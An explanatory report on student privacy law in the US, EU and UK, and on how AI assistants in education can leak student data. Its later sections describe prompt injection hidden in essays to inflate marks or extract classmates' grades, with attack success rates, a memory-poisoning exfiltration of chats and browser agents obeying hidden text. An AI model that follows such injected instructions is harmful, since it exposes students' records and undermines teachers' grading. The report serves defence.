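New York has the most specific security standard and the shortest breach deadline for vendors. Every contract there must include a security plan and a bill of rights for parents. Illinois is better for parents who want to know where their child's data go, because districts must publish a list of the companies they use and the data each receives. California's student privacy law puts no duties on schools, which saves them work but gives parents no such list. The state's breach deadline also covers less student data than it may seem to, because it comes from a general law that applies to information such as medical details and passwords but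 not to grades or essays.

New York has used its law against the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. California Assembly's *AB 1159* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, cites a $750,000 penalty for sharing and selling student data. More recently, New York, California and Connecticut penalised Illuminate Education over a breach.

California has done the most about AI. Its older law covered only services used primarily for school purposes, and only if the company had designed and marketed them for those purposes. A company could argue that it had neither designed nor marketed its general chatbot for schools. The new wording covers a service if the company knows schools use it and has marketed it to them. A student's own ChatGPT account is still outside the law if the company did not design or market that service for schools.

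The law bars companies from using identifiable student data to train generative AI or develop an AI system. An earlier draft allowed training that served the school's purposes and benefited the school, but legislators removed that exception. However, the law says that its prohibitions do not prevent a company from "improving" its own service. The maker of an AI tutor might argue that training the tutor on pupils' chats counts as improving it. This argument seems weak, because it would leave little of the ban in place and legislators had already rejected a narrower exception, but a court may have to decide.

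Companies may still use de-identified data to improve educational products, but they must first offer to show the school how they remove identifying details. If the school reviews the method and finds it inadequate, they cannot use the data. This is stricter than FERPA, under which a company can judge for itself whether its method is adequate. Schools do not have to review the method, though, and few are likely to have the expertise.

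AI vendors may have more trouble with another prohibition, which bars companies from knowingly collecting, using, keeping or disclosing student information about reproductive or sexual health, immigration status, sexual orientation or gender identity. This is easy to apply to a form with fixed questions. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy for every student* describes software for a required college health course that asked students how many sexual partners they had. The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot, because users can type anything. If a pupil tells a writing assistant that she may be pregnant, the vendor has received information that it may not knowingly collect. The word "knowingly" may protect a vendor that never reads students' messages, but not one that scans them for signs of distress. Vendors could delete such messages quickly, though that might also remove a record that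 a counsellor needs.

Students and families will also be able to sue if they have suffered actual damages. They can recover those damages or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as legal costs and possibly punitive damages. They must first give the company 60 days' notice, and it can generally avoid the suit by fixing the problem in that time. The argument for private suits is that public enforcement has been weak. California's existing protections produced one public enforcement action in a decade, according to *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law, strengthening privacy protections for students* (2026) from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which sponsored the bill. Suits may still be rare, because damages are hard to prove when a company has only trained a model on someone's essays.

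### Other state laws on AI in classrooms

FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classroom teaching across 27 states by June 10, 2026. Most enacted laws require schools to adopt policies and contain little about what vendors may do with data. In 2025, Ohio ordered every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, and Illinois told its state board of education to write guidance. Nevada barred public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors and psychologists.

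Idaho's SB 1227, which became law in 2026, is broader. According to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks legislation, it requires a statewide framework, local policies, teacher training and privacy standards for AI tools, and bars schools from replacing human teachers with AI. According to AI Law Wiki's *News May 01 2026* (2026), Maryland's legislature passed a bill on AI guidance for school systems, which was awaiting the governor's signature on May 1. Vermont considered requiring education technology companies to register every year and certify that they comply with privacy law.

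Alabama has published a model purchasing policy that recommends a contract clause restricting how vendors use data, according to ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026). Districts can adopt the policy immediately, but a vendor can refuse to sign a contract that includes the clause. Oregon has passed a law on the design of AI tools for minors, which covers features that encourage compulsive use.

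### The Naviance settlement

Families can sometimes sue under laws unrelated to education. In August 2023, a Chicago student known as Q.J. sued over Naviance, a college and career planning platform for pupils. The defendants were its owner PowerSchool, its previous owner Hobsons, the analytics company Heap and the Chicago Board of Education.

The case concerned third-party code that website owners add to their pages to measure how people use them. The code runs in the student's browser and can send what she clicks or types to another company while she believes she is dealing only with her school. According to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026), the lawsuit alleged that Naviance sent Google, Microsoft and Heap students' names, ID numbers, photographs and survey responses, among other things. Q.J.'s lawyers treated this as interception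 of private communications. The laws they invoked included Illinois's eavesdropping law and California's privacy law, according to *Class Action Accuses PowerSchool of 'Extreme Invasion' of Student Privacy*.

*$17.25M PowerSchool Settlement Resolves Class Action* reports that the defendants agreed to pay $17.25 million and that the court gave preliminary approval on February 27, 2026. The settlement covers students who logged into Naviance between August 18, 2021 and January 23, 2026. It also requires Heap to delete the student data it holds and Chicago's schools to obtain yearly statements of compliance from vendors that handle such data. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the settlement does not decide whether this kind of tracking is illegal.

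An AI assistant that runs in a web page could have the same problem, because analytics code on the page might record a student's questions even if the vendor and the model provider both promise to delete them. A school that asks only about the language model would miss this. The Chicago board is among the defendants, which shows that families may sue the school as well as the vendor.

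## What does European and UK data protection law require?

In the EU and the UK, an institution needs a lawful basis for everything an AI assistant does with information about an identifiable person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR is broader than FERPA or COPPA because it covers information about anyone, including teachers, parents and the classmates a student mentions in a chat. It applies to AI tools just as it does to other software. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026), stresses that the EU's AI Act does not replace the GDPR and generally does not provide a lawful basis for using personal data.

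### The grade question under the GDPR

When a student asks the assistant in her university's learning management system why her history grade fell, the university is the controller, meaning it decides why and how her data is used. The vendor is a processor and may handle the data only on the university's instructions. If the vendor sends her essay to a separate model provider, that company is normally a processor too. The vendor needs the university's authorisation to use this subprocessor and must bind it to the same data protection duties. Each organisation's role depends on what it actually does with the data, even if the contract labels it differently.

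The university also needs a lawful basis. Public universities and state schools usually rely on their public task, which includes teaching and marking and must be established by national law. They cannot use "legitimate interests" for their official tasks, but a private school can if its interests outweigh the risks to the student. Consent is a weak basis for anything tied to coursework, because a student may not feel free to refuse.

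The public task and legitimate interests lawful bases both cover only processing that is necessary for the purpose. The university could argue that it needs a language model to explain grades promptly, because a teacher with 300 students cannot do so for all of them. That seems a good enough reason to retrieve the student's essay and its marks, but a poor reason to save a note that she "has trouble analysing sources" and use it in her other courses.

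Purpose limitation means that an institution that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The student handed in her essay for marking, and using it to explain the mark is closely related to that purpose. Searching her chats for signs of cheating is a different purpose, and so is training a commercial model on her essay. To decide whether either use is compatible, the institution would have to consider how closely the purposes are related, what students would expect and how the reuse could affect them.

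The university must also minimise the data. The assistant needs the history marks, the essay and the teacher's comments, but not her address or her chemistry grades. It can probably answer without sending her name to the model. Under a related rule on storage, when the university no longer needs the conversation, it must delete it or remove everything that identifies her.

Essays and messages need more care because the GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes data on health, ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that reveals such facts indirectly also counts. A student's essay about her girlfriend could therefore qualify, and so could a teacher's message wishing a student a good recovery from an operation.

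To use special category data, the university needs a justification beyond its lawful basis. The main options are explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in law, but neither fits ordinary essay feedback very well. California's new ban on collecting certain sensitive student data applies only to companies that do so knowingly, but the GDPR has no such general limit. Universities can tell students to keep private matters out of their prompts, but it would be unreasonable to bar them from writing essays about their own lives.

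The European Commission proposed changes to EU data protection law in November 2025. According to the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), they would allow the use of sensitive data to develop and operate AI, and recognise that developing or operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The authority expected negotiations to last at least two or three years, and they were still under way in spring 2026. Institutions have to follow the existing rules in the meantime.

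### Access, transfers and breaches

The student can ask the university for a copy of her data, which it must normally provide within one month. Unlike under FERPA, she doesn't have to show that the conversation is an education record. Her questions, the assistant's answers and any saved memory are all information about her. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant in Ireland, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. UK law exempts exam answers from access requests, but not examiners' comments.

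She can also have inaccurate data corrected, though the Court noted in *Nowak* that this does not let candidates fix their wrong answers afterwards. A note that she "has trouble analysing sources" is an opinion, so she might find it easier to object to the university's use of it than to prove it false. Her right to have data deleted does not apply where the university needs the data for its public task.

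The Commission's proposal would let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, if the person has aims unrelated to data protection. A university might then refuse a student who wants her chat logs for a grade appeal. That would be a loss, since disputes like this are a common reason for wanting the records.

Sending a user's question to a server in the United States is an international data transfer, and so is letting an American support team view it on a server in Ireland. The EU allows transfers to US companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the UK allows them under an extension to that framework. For other companies, institutions mostly use standard contract clauses and must check whether the destination country's law undermines them. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it, Philippe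 Latombe, appealed. The Court of Justice struck down both of the framework's predecessors, so an institution that relies on it should have a fallback.

If the assistant shows the student a classmate's grade, that is a personal data breach, even though no hacker was involved. The university must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. One grade shown to one classmate might not require either notice, but a leak of counselling chats would require both. A vendor must alert the university without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no limit in hours. The European Commission wants to extend the university's deadline to 96 hours and require reports only when the risk is high, so regulators would hear about fewer of the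 small leaks that can precede large ones.

### When a vendor uses data for its own purposes

A vendor that decides for itself what to do with student data becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own lawful basis and must tell students what it is doing and answer their access requests. The institution also needs a lawful basis for handing over the data. A "product improvement" clause in a vendor's terms can therefore create duties for both sides. Two long disputes, over Microsoft's software in Austria and Google's in Denmark, show how regulators have applied this rule to schools. Neither was mainly about AI, but both companies also sell AI assistants to schools.

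### Microsoft 365 Education in Austria

An Austrian grammar school gave a pupil an email account and cloud storage in Microsoft 365 Education, which includes Word and Teams. In August and October 2023, her father asked what data the service processed about her, and he found the answers incomplete. In June 2024, noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, helped the family file two complaints, one about access to her data and one about cookies, which are small files that a website stores on a user's device and can use to recognise the device later.

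The first complaint named the school, the regional board of education, the education ministry and Microsoft Corporation, the American parent company. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Bescheid* (2025), its formal decision of October 8, held the school and the ministry jointly responsible. The ministry had negotiated the framework contract, and the school had chosen Microsoft from several providers in 2018. Austrian law divides data protection duties between them, but the authority held that the pupil could take her request to either. It dismissed the complaint against the board, which had no influence on the contract or the use of the software.

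Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was the processor and that the American company was only a subprocessor. However, a Microsoft document for Austrian schools listed purposes for processing data such as internal reporting, business modelling and energy efficiency. Microsoft dismissed the document as a marketing paper, but conceded that it processed data for some of its own business activities. The authority concluded that the American company was a controller for those activities, whatever its role in providing the software.

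The school and the ministry knew little about this. At a hearing in January 2025, which Microsoft did not attend, the ministry's representatives could not explain what the cookies were for or what "business modelling" meant. The authority got the impression that Microsoft had not disclosed everything during the contract negotiations. Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* reports that this lack of information makes it practically impossible for schools to meet their duties. The authority did not accept this as an excuse and held that a controller must answer an access request even if another company has the data, and that Microsoft had to help.

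The authority gave the school and the ministry ten weeks to provide the pupil's files, messages, logs and cookie data, and to tell her what had gone to Microsoft. Microsoft had four weeks to explain its own purposes in language she could understand, and the authority required greater clarity because she was a child. Logs that her side had saved also contained the names of LinkedIn, OpenAI and Xandr, an advertising technology company. The authority did not find that these companies had received her data, but it ordered Microsoft to say whether they had. All three parties also had to delete any remaining data from cookies that the software did not technically need.

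Microsoft appealed on November 11, 2025, and the case is pending, according to noyb's case log, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*. The authority's December newsletter also describes the decision as not yet final.

On January 21, 2026, the authority decided the cookie complaint, finding that Microsoft had placed cookies on the pupil's devices without consent or any other lawful basis. According to noyb (2026), Microsoft's documentation shows that the cookies analyse behaviour, collect browser data and serve advertising. This does not establish that Microsoft showed this pupil targeted advertisements.

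Microsoft defended the cookies as technically necessary for statistics that used only pseudonyms. According to heise's *Not allowed*, the authority replied that Microsoft replaced the identifying details with pseudonyms only after receiving the data, and that the software could work without the statistics. A regulator could give the same reply to an AI vendor that collects identifiable chats and promises to remove the names later. Microsoft also argued that only Ireland's regulator could hear the case, but the authority rejected this because the company makes the essential decisions in the United States.

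The order gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using unnecessary cookies on the pupil without a lawful basis. SpaceDaily reports that a spokesperson told the news agency AFP the company was reviewing the decision. Microsoft maintained that its product meets all required standards and that schools can keep using it lawfully. It is unclear whether Microsoft appealed, though noyb's log showed no appeal as of March 2026.

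Both Austrian orders concern only one pupil's data, and the October decision found nothing unlawful in the software when it processes data solely for school purposes. German authorities had earlier found that Microsoft 365 fell short of the GDPR, but Loschelder (2026), a German law firm, reports that three authorities now accept it under conditions. The Austrian cases therefore do not require schools to abandon Microsoft, but a school does have to know which data the company takes for its own use. The Austrian ministry did not know this, even though it has far more bargaining power than any single school.

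The proceedings were also slow, taking 16 and 19 months, although noyb had pointed out during the first case that a decision was due within six. The authority says that complaints rose noticeably in 2025 while its staff shrank. A pupil who complains in her last two years of school may leave before she gets a decision.

### Google Chromebooks in Denmark

Denmark's dispute began in Helsingør, a town north of Copenhagen, where schools gave pupils Google Chromebook laptops and Google Workspace for Education accounts. A father discovered that his child's school account included a YouTube account that the family knew nothing about. He complained, and in September 2021 Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, ordered the municipality to assess the risks properly.

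The authority found the resulting assessment inadequate. In July 2022, it banned Helsingør from processing pupils' data with the Chromebooks and Workspace, and objected to possible transfers to the United States. The ban came shortly before the new school year, and many lessons depended on the laptops. In September, the authority suspended the ban to give the municipality time to comply. The case began with a local complaint but became national because other municipalities used the same products.

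On January 30, 2024, Denmark's data protection authority ordered 53 municipalities to bring their sharing of pupils' data with Google into line with the law by August 2024. It accepted that Danish school law let them share the data so that Google could provide the service and keep it secure. It found no legal basis for sharing the data so that Google could maintain and improve Workspace, the Chrome browser and ChromeOS, or develop new features. The municipalities could stop sharing data for those purposes or get Google to stop using the data for them, or parliament could create a legal basis.

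The municipalities' association negotiated with Google, which agreed to revised terms that kept pupils' data from being used for Google's own disputed purposes, and the schools kept their Chromebooks. This may be a more useful precedent for AI than the Austrian decisions because it deals directly with product development. A school that lets a vendor improve its models with pupils' chats would need a law that allows it to share them for that purpose, and Danish school law did not allow schools to share pupils' data for product development.

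The number of municipalities involved also contributed a lot to the result. Google had reason to change its terms for 53 municipalities acting together under a regulator's deadline. A single school with the same objection would probably have had to accept the terms or return the laptops.

### Practice in the UK

A UK vendor's role also determines whether it must follow the Children's Code, issued by the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The code sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, such as high privacy settings by default. It does not apply to schools or, under the ICO's guidance, to vendors that handle pupils' data only on a school's instructions. It can apply to vendors that also use the data for their own purposes or sell directly to families. As a result, a tutoring tool might have to meet stricter design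 standards when a parent buys it than when a school does.

During debates on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers told Parliament that the ICO was auditing education technology companies, and they committed to having it write a code of practice for the sector. Such a code could close the gap if it applies to vendors that act only on schools' behalf.

The Department for Education advises schools in England to keep personal data out of generative AI tools unless it is strictly necessary. Its data protection guidance distinguishes open tools, which may store or learn from what people type, from closed tools, which keep the information within the school's control. Staff should not put personal data into open tools. This rule helps teachers decide quickly, but a closed tool can still keep logs for too long or retrieve more data than it needs. The school also has to tell families how it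 uses the tool, and may need to complete a data protection impact assessment before using it.

The department also raises copyright, which US student privacy law does not address. Pupils generally own the rights in their original work, so a school may not let a company train a model on it without permission or a copyright exception. If a child is too young to give permission, the school would need it from a parent. Removing a pupil's name from her story would not change this, because she would still own the copyright.

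The ICO can fine public bodies but usually reprimands them instead. In 2022 it reprimanded the Department for Education, which had given a company access to a database of up to 28 million learners' records. The company used it to help check the ages of people opening online gambling accounts. The ICO said it would have fined the department just over £10 million but for its policy on public bodies. That policy keeps money in public services, but it also means that a school which ignores the department's advice on AI is unlikely to face a large fine.

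The 2025 Act changes the UK GDPR in several ways that affect AI assistants, and most of its data protection provisions took effect in February 2026:

- Institutions answering an access request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. This codifies existing practice, but a university could use it to resist combing through every chat log and backup.
- Online services that children are likely to use must take account of children's need for greater protection when they design their data processing.
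- Since June 2026, organisations must provide a way to complain about data protection, such as an online form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.
- "Recognised legitimate interests", including safeguarding children, no longer require a balancing test. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so it helps private schools and vendors more than state schools.

The Act also relaxes the rules on automated decisions and cookies. A website may now use some cookies without consent to gather statistics for improving its service, if it explains them clearly and lets users object. A British pupil might therefore be unable to use part of the argument that succeeded in Austria, but she would still have a case against advertising cookies, which the exception does not cover.

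### How the GDPR compares with FERPA

| | GDPR (EU and UK) | FERPA (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Institutions and vendors | Institutions that receive federal education funds; vendors mostly through them |
| What it covers | Any information about an identifiable person, with limited exceptions for paper files | Education records, in any form |
| Sharing with a vendor | Allowed with a lawful basis and a processor contract | Needs consent unless an exception applies |
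| Access to records | Normally within one month | Within 45 days |
| Who holds a schoolchild's rights | The child, though parents often act for younger children | The parents, until the child turns 18 or enters college |
| Breach notice | To the regulator within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely; to the people affected if risk is high | None required |
| Remedies | Regulators' orders and fines; claims in court | Complaint to the Education Department; no private suits |

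FERPA and the GDPR differ most outside the institution's own systems. FERPA does not protect what a student types into a personal ChatGPT account. Under the GDPR, OpenAI is itself a controller, so the student can ask it for her data and object to some uses of it. The GDPR also protects the friend whose illness she describes in the chat, even if he attends another school or none.

The GDPR is stricter than FERPA about data that a vendor calls de-identified. Such data are anonymous only if nobody, inside or outside the school community, is reasonably likely to identify the student by any available means, including combining the data with other sources. If a vendor replaces a student's name with a code and keeps the key, the data are still personal data for that vendor. The European Commission has proposed stating in the GDPR that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify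 the person. That could help a model developer that receives coded essays without the key, but not the vendor that coded them.

Parents have a much clearer right of access under FERPA than under UK data protection law. The American mother in the earlier example could read her 15-year-old son's chatbot logs if they are education records. In the UK, a boy of that age would usually be mature enough to exercise his own data protection rights, and Scottish law presumes this from the age of 12. His mother would then generally need his agreement to request the logs for him. In England, parents of pupils at state-maintained schools also have a separate right to see their child's educational record within 15 school days. Whether that record includes chatbot logs is uncertain, so an English school should be as careful as an American one about promising pupils secrecy.

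American students also have a better procedure for disputing what a record says, because FERPA guarantees them a hearing and, if they lose, the right to add a statement to the file. The GDPR lets students correct inaccurate data and complain to a regulator or go to court, but it does not guarantee a hearing at the university. The FERPA hearing could be more useful when a student disputes an assistant's opinion of their work, because an opinion is hard to prove inaccurate.

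When their data leaks or a vendor misuses it, European students can sue the institution or the vendor for compensation, including for distress. FERPA does not allow such lawsuits. Students must still prove that they suffered harm, which may be difficult for a student who learns only that a company analysed her essays.

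## How can an AI assistant itself expose student data?

An AI assistant can expose student data even if nobody breaks into a database. It may retrieve a record that the person asking has no right to see, follow an instruction hidden in an essay, or keep a conversation long after anyone needs it. Some defences, such as giving the assistant access to fewer records, limit how much data can leak. Others, such as telling the model to ignore suspicious text, only make a leak less likely. Institutions should start with limits on access, because these still help when the model makes a mistake.

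### Searches that reach too many records

An AI assistant may show a student her classmates' marks when she asks how the class did on the last essay, if the software builds its search index with an administrator's permissions and does not check each user's rights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in such systems, says exposure also happens because people put personal information in a document without realising that software will later index it. For example, an assistant asked about exam arrangements might reveal a spreadsheet of students' disability accommodations that had sat unnoticed in a shared folder for years.

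The best defence is to enforce permissions in the database, so that forbidden records never reach the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which this method reduced leaks between customers of a shared system from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. A difference of only two leaks is thin statistical evidence, but the method makes sense because a model can't repeat a record it never received. It works only if the permissions are set correctly.

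Access control works less well when a language model decides who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this with invented job roles and reached 85% accuracy, which the paper concludes is too low for deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* also cites a confidentiality filter that missed about a quarter of the cases it should have caught when users did not name the project they were asking about.

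In a group conversation, an assistant needs to check more than the permissions of the person asking. If a teacher asks it a question in a chat that includes students, an answer based on her permissions could show the students a mark that only she may see. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the software should retrieve only what everyone in the conversation may read.

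Teachers can also expose student data when they build a course chatbot and upload files to it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an older experiment in which researchers tested 25 custom versions of ChatGPT and extracted text from the files of every one, using at most two questions each. This may be harder with newer models, but a teacher should still assume that students can read anything she uploads.

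Labels such as "confidential" are a weaker safeguard than permissions. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that in January 2026 Microsoft found its 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails with that label, although organisations had set rules to prevent this. GMX reports that Microsoft told the BBC users had written these emails themselves, so the bug apparently did not give users access to other people's mailboxes. A head of department could still have found details of a misconduct case in a summary she meant to share.

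Microsoft fixed the bug, but even when labels work as designed, they don't block Copilot in every app. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft documentation saying that content excluded from Copilot in some Office apps remains available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. A university that relies on labels therefore has to check whether they work in each app.

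### Instructions in submitted work

A marking tool combines the teacher's instructions and the student's essay into one text, and the model cannot always tell which parts are instructions it should follow. A student can exploit this by adding an instruction to her essay, perhaps in text that software reads but a teacher cannot see. Most experiments on this kind of prompt injection in education have measured whether it raises marks, not whether it leaks data. They still matter for privacy, because a model that follows a student's instruction to raise her mark may also follow her instruction to reveal other people's records.

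Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five models on 30 questions, with 100 real student answers to each. Their attacks used hand-written instructions, instructions that another model had refined by trial and error, and long lists of fake marking examples. On average, the attacks raised the mark 56.9% of the time. That figure counts any rise, however small, and the models were smaller or older than the best ones now available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, but the fake examples often worked on it too.

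Older experiments found even less resistance. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) added one sentence to each of 100 Estonian school essays and had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, mark them without any protection. The average score rose by 6.43 points out of 27.

*When AI Is Fooled* (Milani, Franzoni and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six chatbots of that time, including ChatGPT and Copilot, on 32 real exam answers from a Hong Kong university. When the researchers submitted answers one at a time, the added instruction produced the requested grade in every case. In batches, an instruction asking for a top grade worked between 9% and 63% of the time, depending on the chatbot. Some chatbots' explanations also became less consistent across a batch, so one student's text may affect what a tool writes about others. The evidence for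 this effect is weaker because the researchers rated the explanations themselves.

The best models have since improved a lot. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time. At that rate, if 100 students each tried 15 times, about two would succeed. A school's marking tool may also run on a cheaper, weaker model.

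Text hidden in a document can change what even current assistants do. In November 2026, Howard gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that was invisible on the page (*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, 2026). Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth question anyway. This was a single quiz and the extra answer was harmless, but a teacher reading the printed page would not have known why it was there.

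Developers can try to separate instructions from student text by marking where the essay begins and telling the model to treat it only as data. Li and colleagues found that such warnings hardly changed marks for ordinary answers, but attacks still worked more than 30% of the time on most models. In one small model, the warning weakened the attack most when placed before the student's answer. Separating instructions from student text makes a leak less likely but does not limit how much the model could reveal.

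The same is true of guard models, which screen submissions for suspicious instructions. In the same experiment, one guard caught 96% of the hand-written attacks but only 3% of the fake marking examples. The best guard caught 94% and 78%, respectively. Schools and universities can therefore learn little from a vendor's promise to filter out prompt injection unless the vendor also explains which attacks it tested.

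Research on AI tutors may not fill this gap. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) leaves out attacks through files and LMS connections, partly because tutors mostly handle students' own questions and trusted textbooks. Leaving these out is reasonable for a maths tutor but not for a marking tool, which regularly reads files from students.

Prompt injection can expose private data as well as change marks, as disclosed flaws in other products show. In June 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that combined prompt injection with ordinary web weaknesses. It let attackers steal emails and login codes through specially made links, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft has patched the flaw.

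INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67849* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes a flaw in Moodle, a widely used learning management system. Moodle did not properly clean AI responses before displaying them, so an attacker could use a response to place malicious code on a page and take over the session of anyone who opened it. INCIBE lists the severity as 7.3 out of 10. If a teacher opened the page, the attacker could have reached her students' grades. Software should therefore treat an assistant's answers as untrusted text.

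### Thirty essays, one of them with an instruction

Suppose a graduate teaching assistant uses an AI tool to mark thirty history essays. One essay contains an invisible instruction to reveal the other students' grades, and the model follows it. Whether the grades leave the system depends on which data the tool can read and where it can write.

| What the tool can read | Where it can write | Can other students' grades leave? |
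|---|---|---|
| One essay and the marking criteria, in a new conversation each time | Draft feedback for the teaching assistant | No, because the tool does not have them |
| All thirty essays in one conversation | Draft feedback for the teaching assistant | Yes, if she releases a comment that contains marks the tool gave earlier |
| The essays and the course gradebook | Comments that students see without her approval | Yes, including grades from earlier assignments |
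| The essays and the gradebooks of every course she teaches | Messages and outside websites, without her approval | Yes, from all her courses and to people outside the university |

The tool can leak student data through the feedback it writes. The student who planted the instruction will read the comments on her essay, so they can reveal her classmates' grades to her even if the tool has no email or web access. The university can't close this route, because the tool's job is to write feedback, but it can make sure the tool has no other student's data when writing it. Handling the essays separately costs slightly more, since the model has to read the marking criteria thirty times, but it seems well worth the money.

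An AI tool with the same permissions as the teaching assistant who uses it can still expose student data. She is allowed to see every grade in her section, so the tool is too. If text in a student's essay prompts the tool to open the gradebook, a normal permission check confirms that her account has access but can't detect that the request came from the essay.

Asking an instructor to confirm feedback before it is released helps only if she reads what she approves. A classmate's name would stand out in a two-line comment, but she could easily miss it on the thirtieth page of feedback at midnight. The software could hold back any comment that mentions another student and show it to her separately. This would catch obvious leaks but could miss a comment that describes a classmate without naming him.

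### Agents with a user's rights

Instructure's agent for Canvas "can do anything you can do in Canvas", according to the company's *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, though it asks for approval at key points. An administrator must first turn it on, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*.

Instructure has also set firmer limits. It says the agent will not change grades in the gradebook or act outside the user's permissions. As of April 2026, the agent also could not read uploaded files, which would have blocked an attack through an essay file. But Instructure describes this restriction as a missing feature, so the company may remove it. A malicious instruction might also reach the agent through text that students type directly into Canvas, such as a discussion post.

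Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the access its current task requires. A teacher who wants to move three deadlines doesn't need an agent that can read her messages or open her other courses. Canvas has a permission that controls which administrators may use its agent, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent*. This limits how many people can make a mistake with the agent, but not what it can do for each of them. A safer design would give the agent a temporary account for one course and let it read messages only when the task involves them.

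Users can also bring in agents that the institution never chose. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* warns that agents in web browsers can use a person's accounts and may obey hidden text in an email or on a webpage. It cites a demonstration by David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent logged into Canvas, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. That example is mainly about cheating, but a lecturer's browser agent would be able to open every grade and message that she can. Canvas's controls on its own agent would not apply to the lecturer's agent.

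A teacher's approval is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as messaging a whole class. If an agent asks her to confirm every small step, she will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Institutions can also limit the damage by preventing the agent from sending anything outside the LMS, even if the teacher approves it.

### Chat logs and memories

Even a helpful conversation with an AI assistant can harm a student months later if the vendor has kept it. An administrator may read it, a lawyer may demand it, or an attacker may steal it. The student may have forgotten that it exists, and deleting it from her screen may not delete the copies held by the vendor or the model provider.

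A study by HD Moore, published by the security firm Dragos in November 2026, tested what happens to prompts after people send them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moore's team sent about two million prompts to AI services over five months. Each prompt contained a unique secret, such as a password or a key to an empty cloud account, and went to only one provider, so if anyone tried to use the secret, Moore could tell which service had leaked it.

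The study found that attackers had breached three providers without the providers knowing, resellers had logged prompts, and some services had ignored privacy settings. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts to many companies' models, dropped the three providers. It also stopped listing 125 connections to models as eligible for "zero data retention", according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

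This doesn't show that large cloud companies with university contracts mishandle prompts. The findings matter more for small education vendors, which might use a marketplace or an unfamiliar host to save money. The method could also miss thefts that should worry schools. Moore could detect a stolen password because a thief tried to use it, but someone who steals a student's essay can read it without leaving such a trace.

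Deleting chats quickly limits the damage from a breach. If a vendor deletes chats after 30 days, a thief who copies its logs once gets a month of conversations instead of three years' worth. The vendor also has to delete backups and copies held by subprocessors. If the institution needs some records for longer, such as during a grade appeal, it can save those separately without keeping everyone's chats.

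Memories need their own deletion rule because they can outlast the chats they came from. A saved note that a student "gets anxious before exams" could appear while she is sharing her screen. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that attackers could also use memory to steal conversations. He planted a false memory in ChatGPT's Mac app that made it send him the user's later chats, a flaw OpenAI has since fixed. Schools can avoid most of these problems by turning memory off by default or clearing it at the end of each course.

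### Shared links and mix-ups between users

A student who wants to show a friend one answer may share a link to the whole conversation, including personal details from much earlier in it. The friend can forward the link, and anyone who has it may be able to open the conversation. In the summer of 2025, conversations that ChatGPT users had shared appeared in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box that made their chats discoverable, but many apparently had not understood what that meant, and OpenAI removed the option.

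An institution can limit the risk from shared chat links by requiring a school account to open them and making them expire after a week or two. It could also let students share a single answer instead of the whole chat. A warning on the share button is less reliable, because people get used to dismissing warnings.

Software can also show one user's data to another by mistake. In March 2023, a bug in a component that temporarily stored data let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The language model did not cause this, so training the model better would not have prevented it. In a school, a classmate could learn a lot from even a title such as "Am I being bullied?"

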